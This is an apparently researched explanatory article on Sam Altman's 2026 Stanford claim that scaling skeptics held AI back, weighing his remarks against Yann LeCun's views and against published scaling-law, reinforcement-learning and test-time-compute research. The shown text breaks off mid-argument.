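# Sam Altman's 2026 Stanford claim that scaling skeptics held AI back

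## What Altman said at Stanford

In May 2026, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a class at Stanford University that a generation of researchers had held artificial intelligence (AI) back by being too confident about what scaling could not do. He was answering a question about Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field who considers large language models a dead end. The two men disagree in a long-running debate over whether developers can reach human-level intelligence by making the current kind of AI system bigger or need a different kind.

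A large language model (LLM), such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, is a neural network trained first to predict the next piece of text and then to follow instructions and solve problems. Scaling means improving a model by using more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), more data and more computing power. Developers can scale at several stages. Pretraining is the first and broadest stage, in which the model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, the model tries tasks, and training adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. Test-time compute is the computing power a model uses to work on a problem after training. Scaling laws are fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size, data and computing power. People who argue about "scaling" often don't say which stage they mean, and they can be right about one stage and wrong about another.

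Altman co-founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. He was also president of Y Combinator, which funds and coaches young companies in batches, from 2014 to 2019, according to the biography accompanying STVP's *The Possibilities of AI*, a recording of an earlier Stanford talk. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, often likened to a Nobel Prize for computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on deep learning, as James Manyika recalls in LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026). LeCun later ran AI research at Meta, left, and raised $1 billion for a company that pursues a rival approach, Oreskovic (2026) reported in *Meta's ex AI boss is convinced his former employer is betting on ...*. His approach centres on world models, which are internal models of how a system's surroundings change that the system uses to predict the results of actions.

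According to Semafor's *AI 'godfather' LeCun slights Meta's superintelligence chief Wang* (2026), LeCun has argued since the beginning of the ChatGPT era that scaling LLMs will not lead to superintelligence or artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is roughly a system as capable as a person across most intellectual work. LeCun is therefore a scaling skeptic, someone who doubts that scaling LLMs will lead to human-level intelligence. Many skeptics, including LeCun, accept that LLMs are useful.

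### The class and its date

Altman spoke in Stanford University's *CS 153: Frontier Systems* (2026), a ten-week course on the systems behind AI, from energy and chips to models and applications. Anjney Midha and Michael Abbott taught the course, and the other listed speakers include Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Satya Nadella of Microsoft.

The moderator was very probably Midha, though the transcripts on Chinese sites identify the speaker only as the host. The host opened by tracing the course to the host's own student years at Stanford, especially the class on starting a company that Altman taught there in 2014. Midha fits this description. Murawczyk (2026), in *The Spinodal Moment*, interviewed Midha about undergraduate life at Stanford and about AMP, the company Midha founded to widen access to computing power. AMP also sponsored the course's computing power, according to Stanford University.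 If Midha was the host, Altman was talking to someone whose business, like his own, depends on scale.

Stanford released the video on 15 June 2026, but the class must have taken place on Thursday 21 May. On the recording, Altman says that the main piece of evidence in his answer, a mathematical result by one of OpenAI's models, came "yesterday". OpenAI (2026) announced that result on Wednesday 20 May, and the course met on Tuesdays and Thursdays. Some reports give the date as 21 June, probably because they got the month wrong. That date is impossible because it was a Sunday, the course had ended on 3 June, and Chinese coverage of the video was already out by 17 June.

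### The answer to LeCun

The moderator relayed an audience question about LeCun's view that LLMs are a dead end. Altman began by saying that current models had already surpassed human intelligence in some areas but "seem much worse than people" on very long tasks that require a lot of judgment. The wording comes from the fullest English press account of the exchange, *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back*, on the AI news site The Decoder.

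He then discussed the previous day's news that an OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The result had led mathematicians to wonder what it meant for their field. Altman concluded that LLMs are clearly "capable of figuring out new knowledge".

Reports differ on whether Altman was describing the problem's difficulty or scientists' forecasts at this step. The Decoder paraphrases him as saying that the conjecture had stumped smart people for a long time, and nobody disputes that the problem was hard. In a longer version by the technology outlet 51CTO, carried by the Chinese portal Sina as *OpenAI CEO：AI有80%的概率走向民主化！* (2026), Altman says that many smart scientists had declared until recently that such a thing could not happen. He does not name any scientist who had ruled out a solution by a model, and says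 he was not sure whether LeCun was one of them.

Altman then said that scaling would go much further, and that a whole generation of scientists had held the field back because they were too certain about what scaling would not produce. He granted that world models, LeCun's alternative, matter for things like robotics. But he thought the data clearly supported continued scaling, and said, "Betting against LLMs scaling at this point feels quite misguided to me."

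Altman's reply does not fully answer LeCun's argument, because LeCun's position is narrower than the phrase "dead end" suggests. In a May 2025 interview quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun said that the field would not get to human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs". He can therefore accept the disproof of a conjecture, and any number of further gains in mathematics and programming, and still hold that the systems lack something a person has. Altman named one candidate for what is missing when he conceded that models do badly at long tasks needing judgment. They still disagree about whether more scale will supply it. One result in geometry is good evidence that LLMs can produce new knowledge, but weak evidence on whether scale will supply what is missing.

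In 2023, Altman told students at Cambridge that LLMs alone were unlikely to lead to AGI, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman on AGI*. In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the industry, quotes another Altman talk that predates the Stanford class. In that talk, Altman expected a new architecture to improve on transformers, the design behind today's LLMs, as much as transformers had improved on an older kind of network called the LSTM. These statements don't contradict the Stanford remark, because someone can expect scaling to keep producing gains and also expect to need a new idea. But on whether scaling LLMs is sufficient, Altman's position in 2023 was closer to LeCun's than the Stanford exchange suggests.

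### Critics and identity

In response to a follow-up about the critics, Altman said that some people tie their identity to a position and cannot let go even when the data proves them wrong. He added that this happens "in both directions", which makes the charge fairer, since enthusiasts can cling to a forecast as stubbornly as doubters can. He said the "Twitter trolls" who had predicted OpenAI's failure for years did not bother him.

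One report also attributes the phrase "form of insanity" to Altman. On the recording, the moderator appears to say it, so it should not count as Altman's opinion of the skeptics.

### Altman's own account of why scale pays

Earlier in the class, the moderator had asked Altman to break down the idea of scale as a tool for designing systems. Altman said that he had no satisfying theory of why scale works so well, and that this made him a little nervous about recommending it. He was describing a pattern from his career, in which the most interesting things he had seen involved either abilities that emerge only at large scale or returns that continued far beyond where most people expected them to stop.

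His first example was Y Combinator. He recalled many smart people saying that the programme had grown too big and should fund fewer companies in each batch. They thought the best companies are always obvious, so money and attention for the rest achieve little. Altman thought that much of the programme's success came from connections among the companies within a batch, and that these effects did not exist at a tenth or a hundredth of the size. Nobody had found them before because nobody had funded startups in that way at that scale. He concluded from such cases that when something already works in an interesting way at small scale, and there is a chance to push it to a scale that no one has tried, doing so is usually a good idea.

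Altman then said that when OpenAI decided to scale its models in earnest, most of the leading minds in AI objected. By his account, they said that it would not really work, that it was "barely a scientific result", and that OpenAI had no reason to keep going because it had already shown that bigger models do better. This passage is the closest Altman came to giving evidence for his charge against a generation of scientists. It appears both in Sina and in a transcript by 李佳 (Li Jia), in *奥特曼：廉价Token重塑创业规则*, on the financial site Wallstreetcn.

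Altman's recollection is limited as evidence because he was on the winning side of the argument and gave no names, papers or dates. He also mixes two objections. Some researchers predicted that larger models would not work, which later models can refute. Others accepted that larger models improved but found the improvement dull, which is a judgment about what counts as interesting science. Further improvement does not refute that judgment. These researchers may still have been wrong to discourage the work, but that would be a different mistake from the one Altman described in his answer about LeCun.

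The same transcripts include an account of the obstacles to scaling. Li's transcript, an AI-assisted translation with some cuts, attributes it to the moderator, while Sina's attributes it to Altman. Sina's attribution is surely correct, because the speaker describes what happened when "we" scaled AI models. In this account, running one training job across 10,000 or 100,000 graphics processors seemed crazy, and nobody had thought of trying it. Scaling also required capital and a business that could justify the risk. Researchers asked why the lab, if it had so much computing power, did not spread it over all its projects.

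In response to the next question, Altman described how OpenAI had answered that last objection. Many people had wanted a more varied portfolio, he said, and OpenAI told them that it would bet on scaled deep learning and would fail if the bet was wrong. He found this clarity powerful. He also gave an explanation for the doubts that doesn't involve identity. Evolution did not equip people to think well about exponential growth, he said, so they struggle to imagine that scaling laws, revenue or the complexity an organisation can handle will keep rising in that way. Altman thus attributed the skepticism, within one class, both to a common human difficulty with exponential growth and to a refusal to give up a cherished position. These explanations call for different evidence, and only the second is much of a criticism of the skeptics.

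His general rule also deserves some caution. It draws on the things he found most interesting in his career, a selection that tends to leave out projects that grew large and disappointed. Altman also cited broader evidence, saying that among companies that had scaled in all sorts of ways there was almost always something interesting to find. But finding "something interesting" is a much weaker result than reaching human-level intelligence.

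### Coverage, and what others said

News outlets emphasized different parts of the talk. The Decoder put the accusation against researchers in its headline. Sina's headline gave Altman's estimate that AI has an 80% chance of becoming democratised, and its article opened with his line about betting against scaling and his answer to LeCun. Li led with cheap tokens, the units of text companies use to measure usage of their models, and the shortage of computing power, and listed scale third of four main points. Neither Chinese summary mentions the accusation that skeptics had held the field back.

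According to The Decoder, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, had "recently made similar remarks", but the site does not specify which. The most likely match is what Amodei told the *Financial Times* in April 2026. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei declares "there is no end to the rainbow"* quotes him as saying, "We don't see anything slowing down," and he was convinced that what he calls the "big blob of compute" has a long way to go. These remarks support Altman's claim that scaling has room left, but do not address his charge against a generation of scientists. Both men run companies that sell the use of LLMs, so their agreement carries less weight than the same opinion from someone without that commercial interest.

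LeCun does not appear to have replied to Altman directly, but he spoke publicly on the same themes twice in June. At VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris, he called people who believe that scaling LLMs leads to superintelligence "LLM pilled" and said "now they're hypnotized". According to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, LeCun granted that LLMs are useful and even superhuman at translation and some coding, but considered them "simply not a path to human-level intelligence". He also complained of a monoculture in which every lab poaches the same engineers and chases the same benchmarks, so that nobody can risk deviating. This is nearly the reverse of Altman's accusation, as each man thinks the other side is in the grip of a belief.

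The other occasion was a CNBC interview, days after Stanford released the video. LeCun argued there that investors were paying for most people's use of AI, and that the labs would have to raise prices or cut costs to avoid what he called "a big bubble explosion", as The Next Web reported. That is a prediction about business, and even a crash would leave the scientific question open, because a company can go bankrupt selling a technology that keeps improving. LeCun was already criticizing AI before Altman spoke. On 1 April he told an audience that "AI sucks", because systems that can manipulate language fool people into thinking they are smart, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026).

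### Five claims in one answer

Altman's remarks run together five claims. Each can be true while others are false, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

1. Skeptics were wrong about what scaling would produce. To test this, one needs predictions with a name and a date, specific enough that a later model could fulfil or refute them. A skeptic who said that no LLM would ever find new mathematics has lost. A skeptic who said that LLMs would fall short of human-level intelligence has not lost yet, on Altman's own description of how they handle long tasks.

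2. They were too certain. Being wrong and being overconfident are different faults. A forecaster who gave scaling a 30% chance of success in 2019 may have read the evidence of that year sensibly, and one who flatly ruled it out may not have. The measure is what people could have known when they spoke, and how firmly they spoke.

3. Attachment to a position explains their certainty. This is a claim about motive. It requires cases in which people kept a view after the evidence had turned against it, and it has to beat duller explanations: that they had technical reasons, that they meant something else by intelligence, or that they think poorly about exponentials, as Altman says most people do. By his own "in both directions", the same test applies to those who bet on scale.

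4. Their doubt delayed the field. Here the question is one of cause and effect, and it turns on what would have happened otherwise. Someone would have to show that doubt kept money, chips or talented people away from scaling, and that progress would have come sooner with them. Altman's story from inside OpenAI supplies a possible mechanism, in the researchers who wanted to spread computing power over many projects. But it is also a story in which the company overruled them and went ahead.

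5. Betting against further scaling is a mistake. This claim concerns the future, and it could fail even if the skeptics were wrong about everything up to now, because a trend can hold for years and then flatten. It also depends on what the bet is. Wagering that larger models will stop improving is much riskier than wagering that LLMs will need a partner, such as a world model, before they match people. Someone who puts money into LeCun's approach needs only the second wager to come good.

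## What the scaling graphs show and what they leave out

Altman has long treated a set of graphs as a main argument for scaling. In a 2024 interview with the chief executive of Y Combinator, he described OpenAI's early faith that deep learning would improve with scale, and the measurements that then seemed to confirm it. He said that "at some point you have to just look at the scaling laws" and keep going. Marcus quotes the interview in *An AI rumor you won’t want to miss* to dispute it.

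The graphs plot a model's error at predicting text against the resources used to train it, and the error falls along a steady line as those resources increase. Neither axis measures reasoning, usefulness or intelligence, and much of the dispute between Altman and the skeptics is about how much these improve as the error falls.

### The straight lines of 2020

The best-known graphs come from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, a 2020 OpenAI paper by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, including Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. They trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of web text and measured each model's cross-entropy loss. This is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, averaged over the whole text. A model that was always certain and right would have a loss of zero.

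The loss followed a power law. When the number of parameters N is the only bottleneck, the loss is proportional to N^−0.076, which is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. Because the exponent is small, doubling the parameters lowers the loss by only about 5%. When training compute is allocated optimally, the exponent for compute is about −0.050, so ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%.

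The compute trend held over eight orders of magnitude, a factor of a hundred million, and the parameter trend over six. The data trend covered only a little more than two. Within the transformer family, design details mattered much less than scale. Kaplan and colleagues found that changing the ratio of a network's width to its depth by a factor of 40 shifted the loss only slightly. A lab that believed these results had less reason to tinker with the network's shape and more reason to buy chips. The researchers saw no bend at the upper end, though they noted that the line must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

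### Chinchilla's correction

Labs also use such graphs to decide how to divide compute between a bigger model and more training text. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that most of any increase should go into size. They advised a lab with ten times the compute to make its model about 5.5 times bigger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), this advice led to very large models such as GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. Later models grew to 280 billion and then 530 billion parameters but were still trained on roughly 300 billion tokens.

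Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind found that the advice was wrong. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), they trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and concluded that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion. Part of the discrepancy came from the learning rate, which sets how far each training step adjusts the parameters and normally declines on a schedule. The OpenAI team had used one schedule for all its models. A run measured partway through a long schedule looks worse than a run planned to be short, which distorted the team's estimate of how much more text helps. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) lists other causes that later researchers identified, such as differences in whether the parameter count includes those that encode the vocabulary.

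To test their conclusion, Hoffmann and colleagues built a model called Chinchilla with the same compute budget as Gopher, DeepMind's earlier 280-billion-parameter model. Chinchilla had a quarter as many parameters and was trained on more than four times as many tokens, 1.4 trillion. It beat Gopher across a wide range of tasks. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, it scored 67.5%, more than seven points higher than Gopher.

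A second, larger measurement confirmed the downward line but overturned the advice that came with it. Labs were right to look at the graphs, but they could still make expensive mistakes in reading them. For about two years, leading labs had built models that were too big for the amount of text they trained on.

### A worked example

Hoffmann and colleagues summed up their measurements in one formula:

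L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the loss at the end of pretraining.
- N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.
- E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text. Language is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect predictor makes errors.
- A/N^α is the penalty for having a finite model, and B/D^β the penalty for training on a finite amount of text.
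- A and B set the size of these penalties, while α and β set how fast they shrink.

The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the penalty for size comes to 0.083 and the penalty for text to 0.163. Adding E gives a loss of about 1.94.

Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so making both the model and the text ten times larger raises it a hundredfold. The penalties shrink to 0.038 and 0.086, and the loss drops to about 1.81. The reducible part of the loss, meaning everything above E, falls by half, from 0.247 to 0.124. A second hundredfold increase would halve it again, lowering the loss by half as much as the first increase did while using a hundred times as much compute.

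A loss of 1.94 means that the model gives the correct next token a probability of about 14%, taking the geometric mean over the text. At 1.81 the figure is 16%, and at the floor it is 18%. Averaging over all tokens makes the gain from a hundredfold increase in spending look small, because most tokens in ordinary text are either easy or nearly impossible to predict, and the few that depend on following an argument barely affect the average.

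The constants are less certain than they look. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI recovered 240 data points from a figure in the DeepMind paper and fitted the formula again. They obtained E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37. The DeepMind team confirmed that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early, and rounding made the published fit worse. The stated error margins were also implausibly narrow, since they would have required about 600,000 training runs and DeepMind probably had fewer than 500.

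| Model and text | Loss, constants of Hoffmann and colleagues | Loss, constants of Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| 700 billion parameters, 14 trillion tokens | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| 7 trillion parameters, 140 trillion tokens | 1.75 | 1.85 |
| Unlimited | 1.69 | 1.82 |

The re-estimate strengthened the practical advice. The new constants imply about 20 training tokens per parameter, the ratio DeepMind used, whereas the old ones implied about 70. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) confirms, from a more exact reading of the same figure, that model size and training text should grow together and that only the stated precision was wrong.

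The two fits differ most in where they put the floor. With the new constants, Chinchilla was 0.16 above it instead of 0.25, which leaves over a third less room for improvement. Anyone who wants to know how far pretraining can go needs that number, but the graphs give only a rough estimate of it.

### From prediction error to ability

People use models for answers, programs and proofs, so a lower loss matters to them only if it improves performance on those. There are good reasons to expect that it will. Following a derivation, for example, helps a model predict the next line. Lourie and colleagues rely on other researchers' finding that models with the same loss have the same abilities, even when their sizes and architectures differ, if they trained on the same data. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) reports a related pattern, in which a model's loss on one body of text predicts its loss on another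 by a power law that depends largely on the training data.

Forecasting a model's abilities is harder than forecasting its loss, partly because a small improvement on each step of a task can greatly raise the chance of completing the whole task. Suppose a task takes ten steps and one wrong step ruins the result. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes 11% of its attempts. At 90% per step it completes 35%, and at 95% it completes 60%. A researcher who had tested only small models would have seen almost no successes to extrapolate from.

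In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) checked whether performance on 46 tasks from an earlier study rose smoothly and predictably as pretraining loss fell. It did on 18, or 39%. On the rest, performance jumped suddenly, fluctuated, rose and then fell, showed no trend, or got worse. Changing the text used to measure the loss could also reverse which of two training datasets appeared better.

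Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple got far better results later that year in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025). They ran 130 training experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and fitted curves that predict scores on 12 benchmarks directly from training compute, without first predicting the loss. They then used the curves to predict the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times more compute than any in the fit. The predictions were off by about 2 percentage points on average and by 5.6 points at worst, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

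These results conflict less than they seem to. Lourie and colleagues used other people's experiments and whatever tasks those included. The Apple team trained its own models under one consistent recipe, with a fixed ratio of text to parameters in this test, and evaluated them on benchmarks already in wide use. It also excluded from the fit any run that scored within five points of random guessing. That is sensible statistics, but it means the method provides little evidence about abilities that small models lack altogether, which are the kind Altman and the skeptics argue about.

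A forecast's reliability also depends on how far it extrapolates. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) reports that forecasts of success rates on one benchmark were dependable only when the largest model in the fit had at least about a hundredth of the target model's compute. OpenAI extrapolated further with GPT-4. According to Krajewski and colleagues, the company predicted average performance on a programming test from models with a thousandth of the compute, although individual problems did not always follow the trend.

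In the largest study, *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) gathered scores for about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026, built by many different groups. They estimated the score that 98% of models fall below at each level of pretraining compute, then checked whether a line fitted to older models still held for newer ones. On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models below the line was within two percentage points of 98%. On hard mathematics problems, the line kept rising. Newer models did better than older ones with the same pretraining compute, so something other than bigger pretraining runs was improving their mathematics.

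### Reinforcement learning and test-time compute

In 2020, scaling mostly meant pretraining. By the time of the Stanford class, it also covered reinforcement learning and test-time compute, and each has its own curve.

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) provides the main measurements for reinforcement learning. It reports that OpenAI increased reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between its reasoning models o1 and o3. The researchers' own experiments took over 400,000 processor hours. They found that performance follows an S-shaped curve as compute grows, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then leveling off at a ceiling. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 processor hours of one run on an 8-billion-parameter model closely predicted the result at 100,000.

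With the model and training data fixed, the ceiling depended on the training recipe, and some small details of the recipe had large effects. Increasing the numerical precision of one calculation raised the ceiling from 52% to 61% of the mathematics problems set aside for testing. A larger model also had a higher ceiling. A lab that only runs the same recipe for longer will therefore stop gaining, and will then need a better method or a better starting model.

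Pretraining supplies the model that reinforcement learning starts from, so the two kinds of scaling reinforce each other. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports that models with lower pretraining loss consistently perform better after reinforcement learning, and that this relationship becomes clearer as reinforcement learning compute grows.

It is less clear whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities or draws out existing ones. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two open models of 12 and 14 billion parameters on mathematics problems. In most cases, and especially in mathematics, training made a model better at solving a problem on the first try, but the model solved fewer problems than before when it had 1,024 tries at each. That fits the idea that training concentrates the model on methods it already had.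 One exception was a puzzle task that the larger model had rarely solved, where success rose from 3.8% to 9.9% on the first try and from 34% to 51% with 1,024 tries. Cheng and colleagues also used scaling curves fitted early in training to predict the later stages, with accuracy that varied by training mixture and subject.

Test-time compute gives similarly uneven returns. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the UK AI Security Institute, tested 12 leading models released between April 2025 and April 2026. It let them work for much longer than usual on seven benchmarks, though not every model took every test. On FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, going from one million to ten million tokens per attempt added 11.7 percentage points on average, but the gain varied widely and the test used only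 12 problems. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of real software engineering tasks, going from about 16 million to 30 million tokens added 0.3 points. On a set of hacking challenges, all ten models tested were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens.

Newer models tended to gain more from the extra time. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models in the comparison, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off early, while most of the newer ones kept improving. So a plateau in one generation of models is only weak evidence that the next will level off at the same point.

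Even so, the returns shrink for any given system. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) follows four agent systems on four benchmarks from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. All of them kept improving, but the gain from each tenfold increase in tokens peaked early and then shrank. Past a certain point, starting several independent attempts was more efficient than prolonging one. In *FutureSim* (2026), a test of forecasting world events, GPT-5.5 grew more accurate as its reasoning effort increased, but the highest setting brought no gain over the second highest.

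Altman has taken an interest in the parallel approach. Cheeky Pint (2026) advertises its October podcast interview with him, *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence*, as including his explanation of why test-time compute "unlocks massive agent swarms", meaning large groups of AI agents working together on a job.

### Did pretraining run out of steam?

In November 2024 Marcus wrote that he strongly suspected "pure scaling" had reached diminishing returns. He cited a press report about OpenAI by Amir Efrati, an interview with the investor Marc Andreessen, and what he acknowledged was only a rumour that a second large company had run into the same problem.

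Diminishing returns in the ordinary sense are part of the scaling law. In the worked example, the second hundredfold increase in compute brings half the gain of the first, so a lab whose gains shrink at that rate is getting the results the formula predicts. A very large model that finished training with a loss well above the predicted value would be evidence against the law, but Marcus cites no such measurement. Outsiders have little chance to make one because the leading labs seldom publish the losses of their largest models.

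A shortage of text is a more concrete worry. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated, by one of their methods, that a model with a trillion parameters should train on about 26 trillion tokens, and one with ten trillion parameters on about 290 trillion. If a lab has only 14 trillion tokens, the penalty for finite text stays at 0.086 however large the model becomes, so with the published constants its loss can't fall below about 1.78. Labs can repeat text or generate more, but the original formula assumes fresh text throughout. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) offers a formula for the data-limited case. In a separate test with plenty of data, the new formula also predicted the results of seven large training runs substantially better than Chinchilla's form did. Those runs used up to 5.4 times the compute of the runs used to fit the new formula.

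Later evidence makes it unlikely that pretraining stopped working. A lower pretraining loss still leads to better results after reinforcement learning, and pretraining compute still accounts well for the best open models' results on several benchmarks. Overall progress also continued after the 2024 reports. McFadyen and colleagues found that later models could solve more of the tasks on all six benchmarks where they made the comparison. None of this evidence isolates the return on the largest pretraining runs, which was the subject of the reports. Most likely, those runs kept producing modest and expensive gains, and labs got more for each additional dollar by spending it on the other two stages. That would have felt like a slowdown to anyone who expected each bigger pretraining run to bring another large improvement.

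### Fitted curves and laws of nature

Marcus's more basic objection is that scaling laws "are not physical laws", only empirical generalizations that held while there was enough fresh data and compute. According to Dubach's *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, the computer scientist Sara Hooker argues in her essay *On the slow death of scaling* that the laws reliably predict only pretraining loss, and that the results for actual performance are "murky or inconsistent".

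They are right about what kind of law this is. According to *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025), it is still unclear why loss falls as a power law. Theory gave Hoffmann and colleagues some guidance on the form of their equation, but it suggested exponents of about one half, and they measured 0.34 and 0.28. The smooth curve also depends on well-tuned training, so a careless lab can easily miss it. Lourie and colleagues saw no scaling law when they tried only four combinations of training settings for each size of small model, but they got an accurate one with 256 combinations.

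But a regularity can be trustworthy before anyone can explain it. Astronomers were right to use Kepler's laws of planetary motion, which fitted the observations for decades before Newton explained them. Trust in a pattern should depend on how widely it has held, and here the defenders of scaling have a strong reply. The compute trend of Kaplan and colleagues already covered eight orders of magnitude, and researchers have since found similar curves well outside language. In *Predict before you train* (2026), particle physicists fitted a scaling law to small models and then trained five larger ones, with up to 113 times the compute. Every prediction was within 1% of the measured loss.

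That record makes it unreasonable to expect the loss curve to break at the next step, but it gives much less support to claims about ability. The benchmark forecasts described above were tested at between about seven and a thousand times the compute used to fit them, with mixed results. No such curve supports the forecast that scaling will produce human-level intelligence, because nobody has a measure of human-level intelligence to plot.

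Hooker's best-known examples are weaker than the general argument. Dubach repeats two of them: Llama-3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of its parameters. These comparisons refute the cruder belief that the biggest model wins, because they show that parameter count is a bad guide to quality when models differ in data, training and age. They do not contradict a scaling law that also counts training text and applies to one training recipe at a time. A scaling law had predicted a similar result, in which Chinchilla outperformed a model four times its size.

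### Altman on the next architecture

Altman himself said in the same Stanford class that he expected the training pipeline, the series of stages that produces a finished model, to be rewritten. In the spring 2026 talk in which he bet on a successor to the transformer, Marcus quotes him as saying he would look for such a "mega breakthrough" with AI's help.

Marcus treats the remark as a surrender and a sign that insiders are losing faith in pure scaling. He contrasts it with Altman's statement fourteen months earlier that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. He also counts Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who thinks scaling crowded out ideas, among the insiders losing faith.

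The bet is compatible with the Stanford claim, and a better architecture would make scale more valuable. Hoffmann and colleagues urged future researchers to raise the two exponents in their formula. If both were one half, a hundredfold increase in compute would cut the reducible loss to less than a third, whereas today's exponents only halve it. The transformer was itself a new architecture, and the major expansion of language models came after it. Someone who expects to find the next one has reason to want more chips ready for it.

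The remark is much harder to reconcile with the idea that scale alone is enough. How close it brings Altman to LeCun depends on what the new architecture is. If it still learned by predicting text, it would be another LLM, and Altman would have been right to bet on LLMs. In the quoted passage, Altman doesn't rule out an architecture that learns in some other way, which would fit LeCun's position better.

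Altman's complaint about other people's certainty is also somewhat awkward. Marcus recalls that Altman ridiculed him in 2022 for arguing that scaling would not lead to AGI and that the field would need new architectures. Altman now accepts the second claim, at least as a bet, but he has not conceded the first, despite Marcus's headline. Betting that a much better architecture exists implies only that today's LLMs would probably be a slower and more expensive way to reach AGI, not that they could never get there.

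## Why Yann LeCun calls language models a dead end

Six days before Altman's class, the technology podcast Unsupervised Learning released *Yann LeCun on Leaving Meta, Breaking The LLM Paradigm* (2026), an interview in which LeCun explained why he considers LLMs useful but a dead end on the path to human-level intelligence. According to the episode's description, his reasons are that they can't predict the consequences of their actions, plan, or model the messy physical world.

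In his conversation with Manyika, LeCun says he is certain that machines will one day match humans in every domain. But he rejects the belief that "we already have the proper paradigm" and only need to scale it up, and he expects the field to need a few conceptual breakthroughs first. He also measures AI against animals, which he thinks understand the physical world and plan far better than any current AI system. In a 2025 lecture in Paris that Language Log transcribed, he called for systems that learn world models from sensory input, have a consistent memory, and can plan and reason.

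### The child and the internet

One of LeCun's favourite arguments compares an LLM's training text with what a small child sees. 凤凰网's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) reports the numbers from a recent interview. A typical LLM trains on about 20 trillion tokens, and nearly all the public text on the internet totals 20 to 30 trillion. At three bytes per token, that is 60 to 90 terabytes, which LeCun rounds to 100. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries roughly 2 megabytes per second to the brain, for a total of 115 terabytes. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

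The arithmetic is correct, but the two totals are about equal, so they can't show that LLMs get too little data. LeCun seems to agree. At the RAISE conference in July 2026, he used the same comparison to argue that data is not the constraint, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*. His argument depends on what the data contain. Text covers a narrow and abstract part of human knowledge, and writers leave out much of what every reader already knows about how objects behave.

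Bytes are also a poor measure of information. One moment's view is nearly the same as the next, so most of the child's 115 terabytes is repetition, while a writer usually chooses words to tell the reader something new. A defender of LeCun can answer that repetition helps a learner find regularities. People blind from birth are a harder problem for the argument, because they receive almost nothing through the optic nerve and still reach human-level intelligence. Their case undermines a calculation that counts only sight, though it doesn't prove that words are enough, since they also learn from touch, hearing and movement.

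Large amounts of visual data are not enough either, at least with current methods. V-JEPA 2, a video model LeCun helped build at Meta, was trained on more than a million hours of video, about 60 times a four-year-old's waking life. The video was low resolution, but the model still falls far short of a four-year-old. Part of the difference may be that a child can experiment. LeCun describes eight-month-olds who throw toys off a highchair and watch them fall, apparently to check that gravity applies to everything.

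LeCun's argument is more persuasive when it is about the speed of learning. In Seoul in October 2026, he said that any teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice, whereas nobody has built a car that can drive itself everywhere or a robot that can do new tasks without training. *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (凤凰网, 2026) quotes him as concluding that language is easy for machines and reality is hard. Even allowing for the many years a teenager has spent seeing and moving before the first driving lesson, the gap shows that current systems learn inefficiently. It doesn't settle whether enough data and computing power could make up for that.

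### Errors that multiply

In talks from 2023 onward, LeCun also argued that generating text one token at a time is a fatal flaw in itself. Suppose that each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course. If errors are independent of each other and no later token can repair one, the chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is

(1 − e)^n

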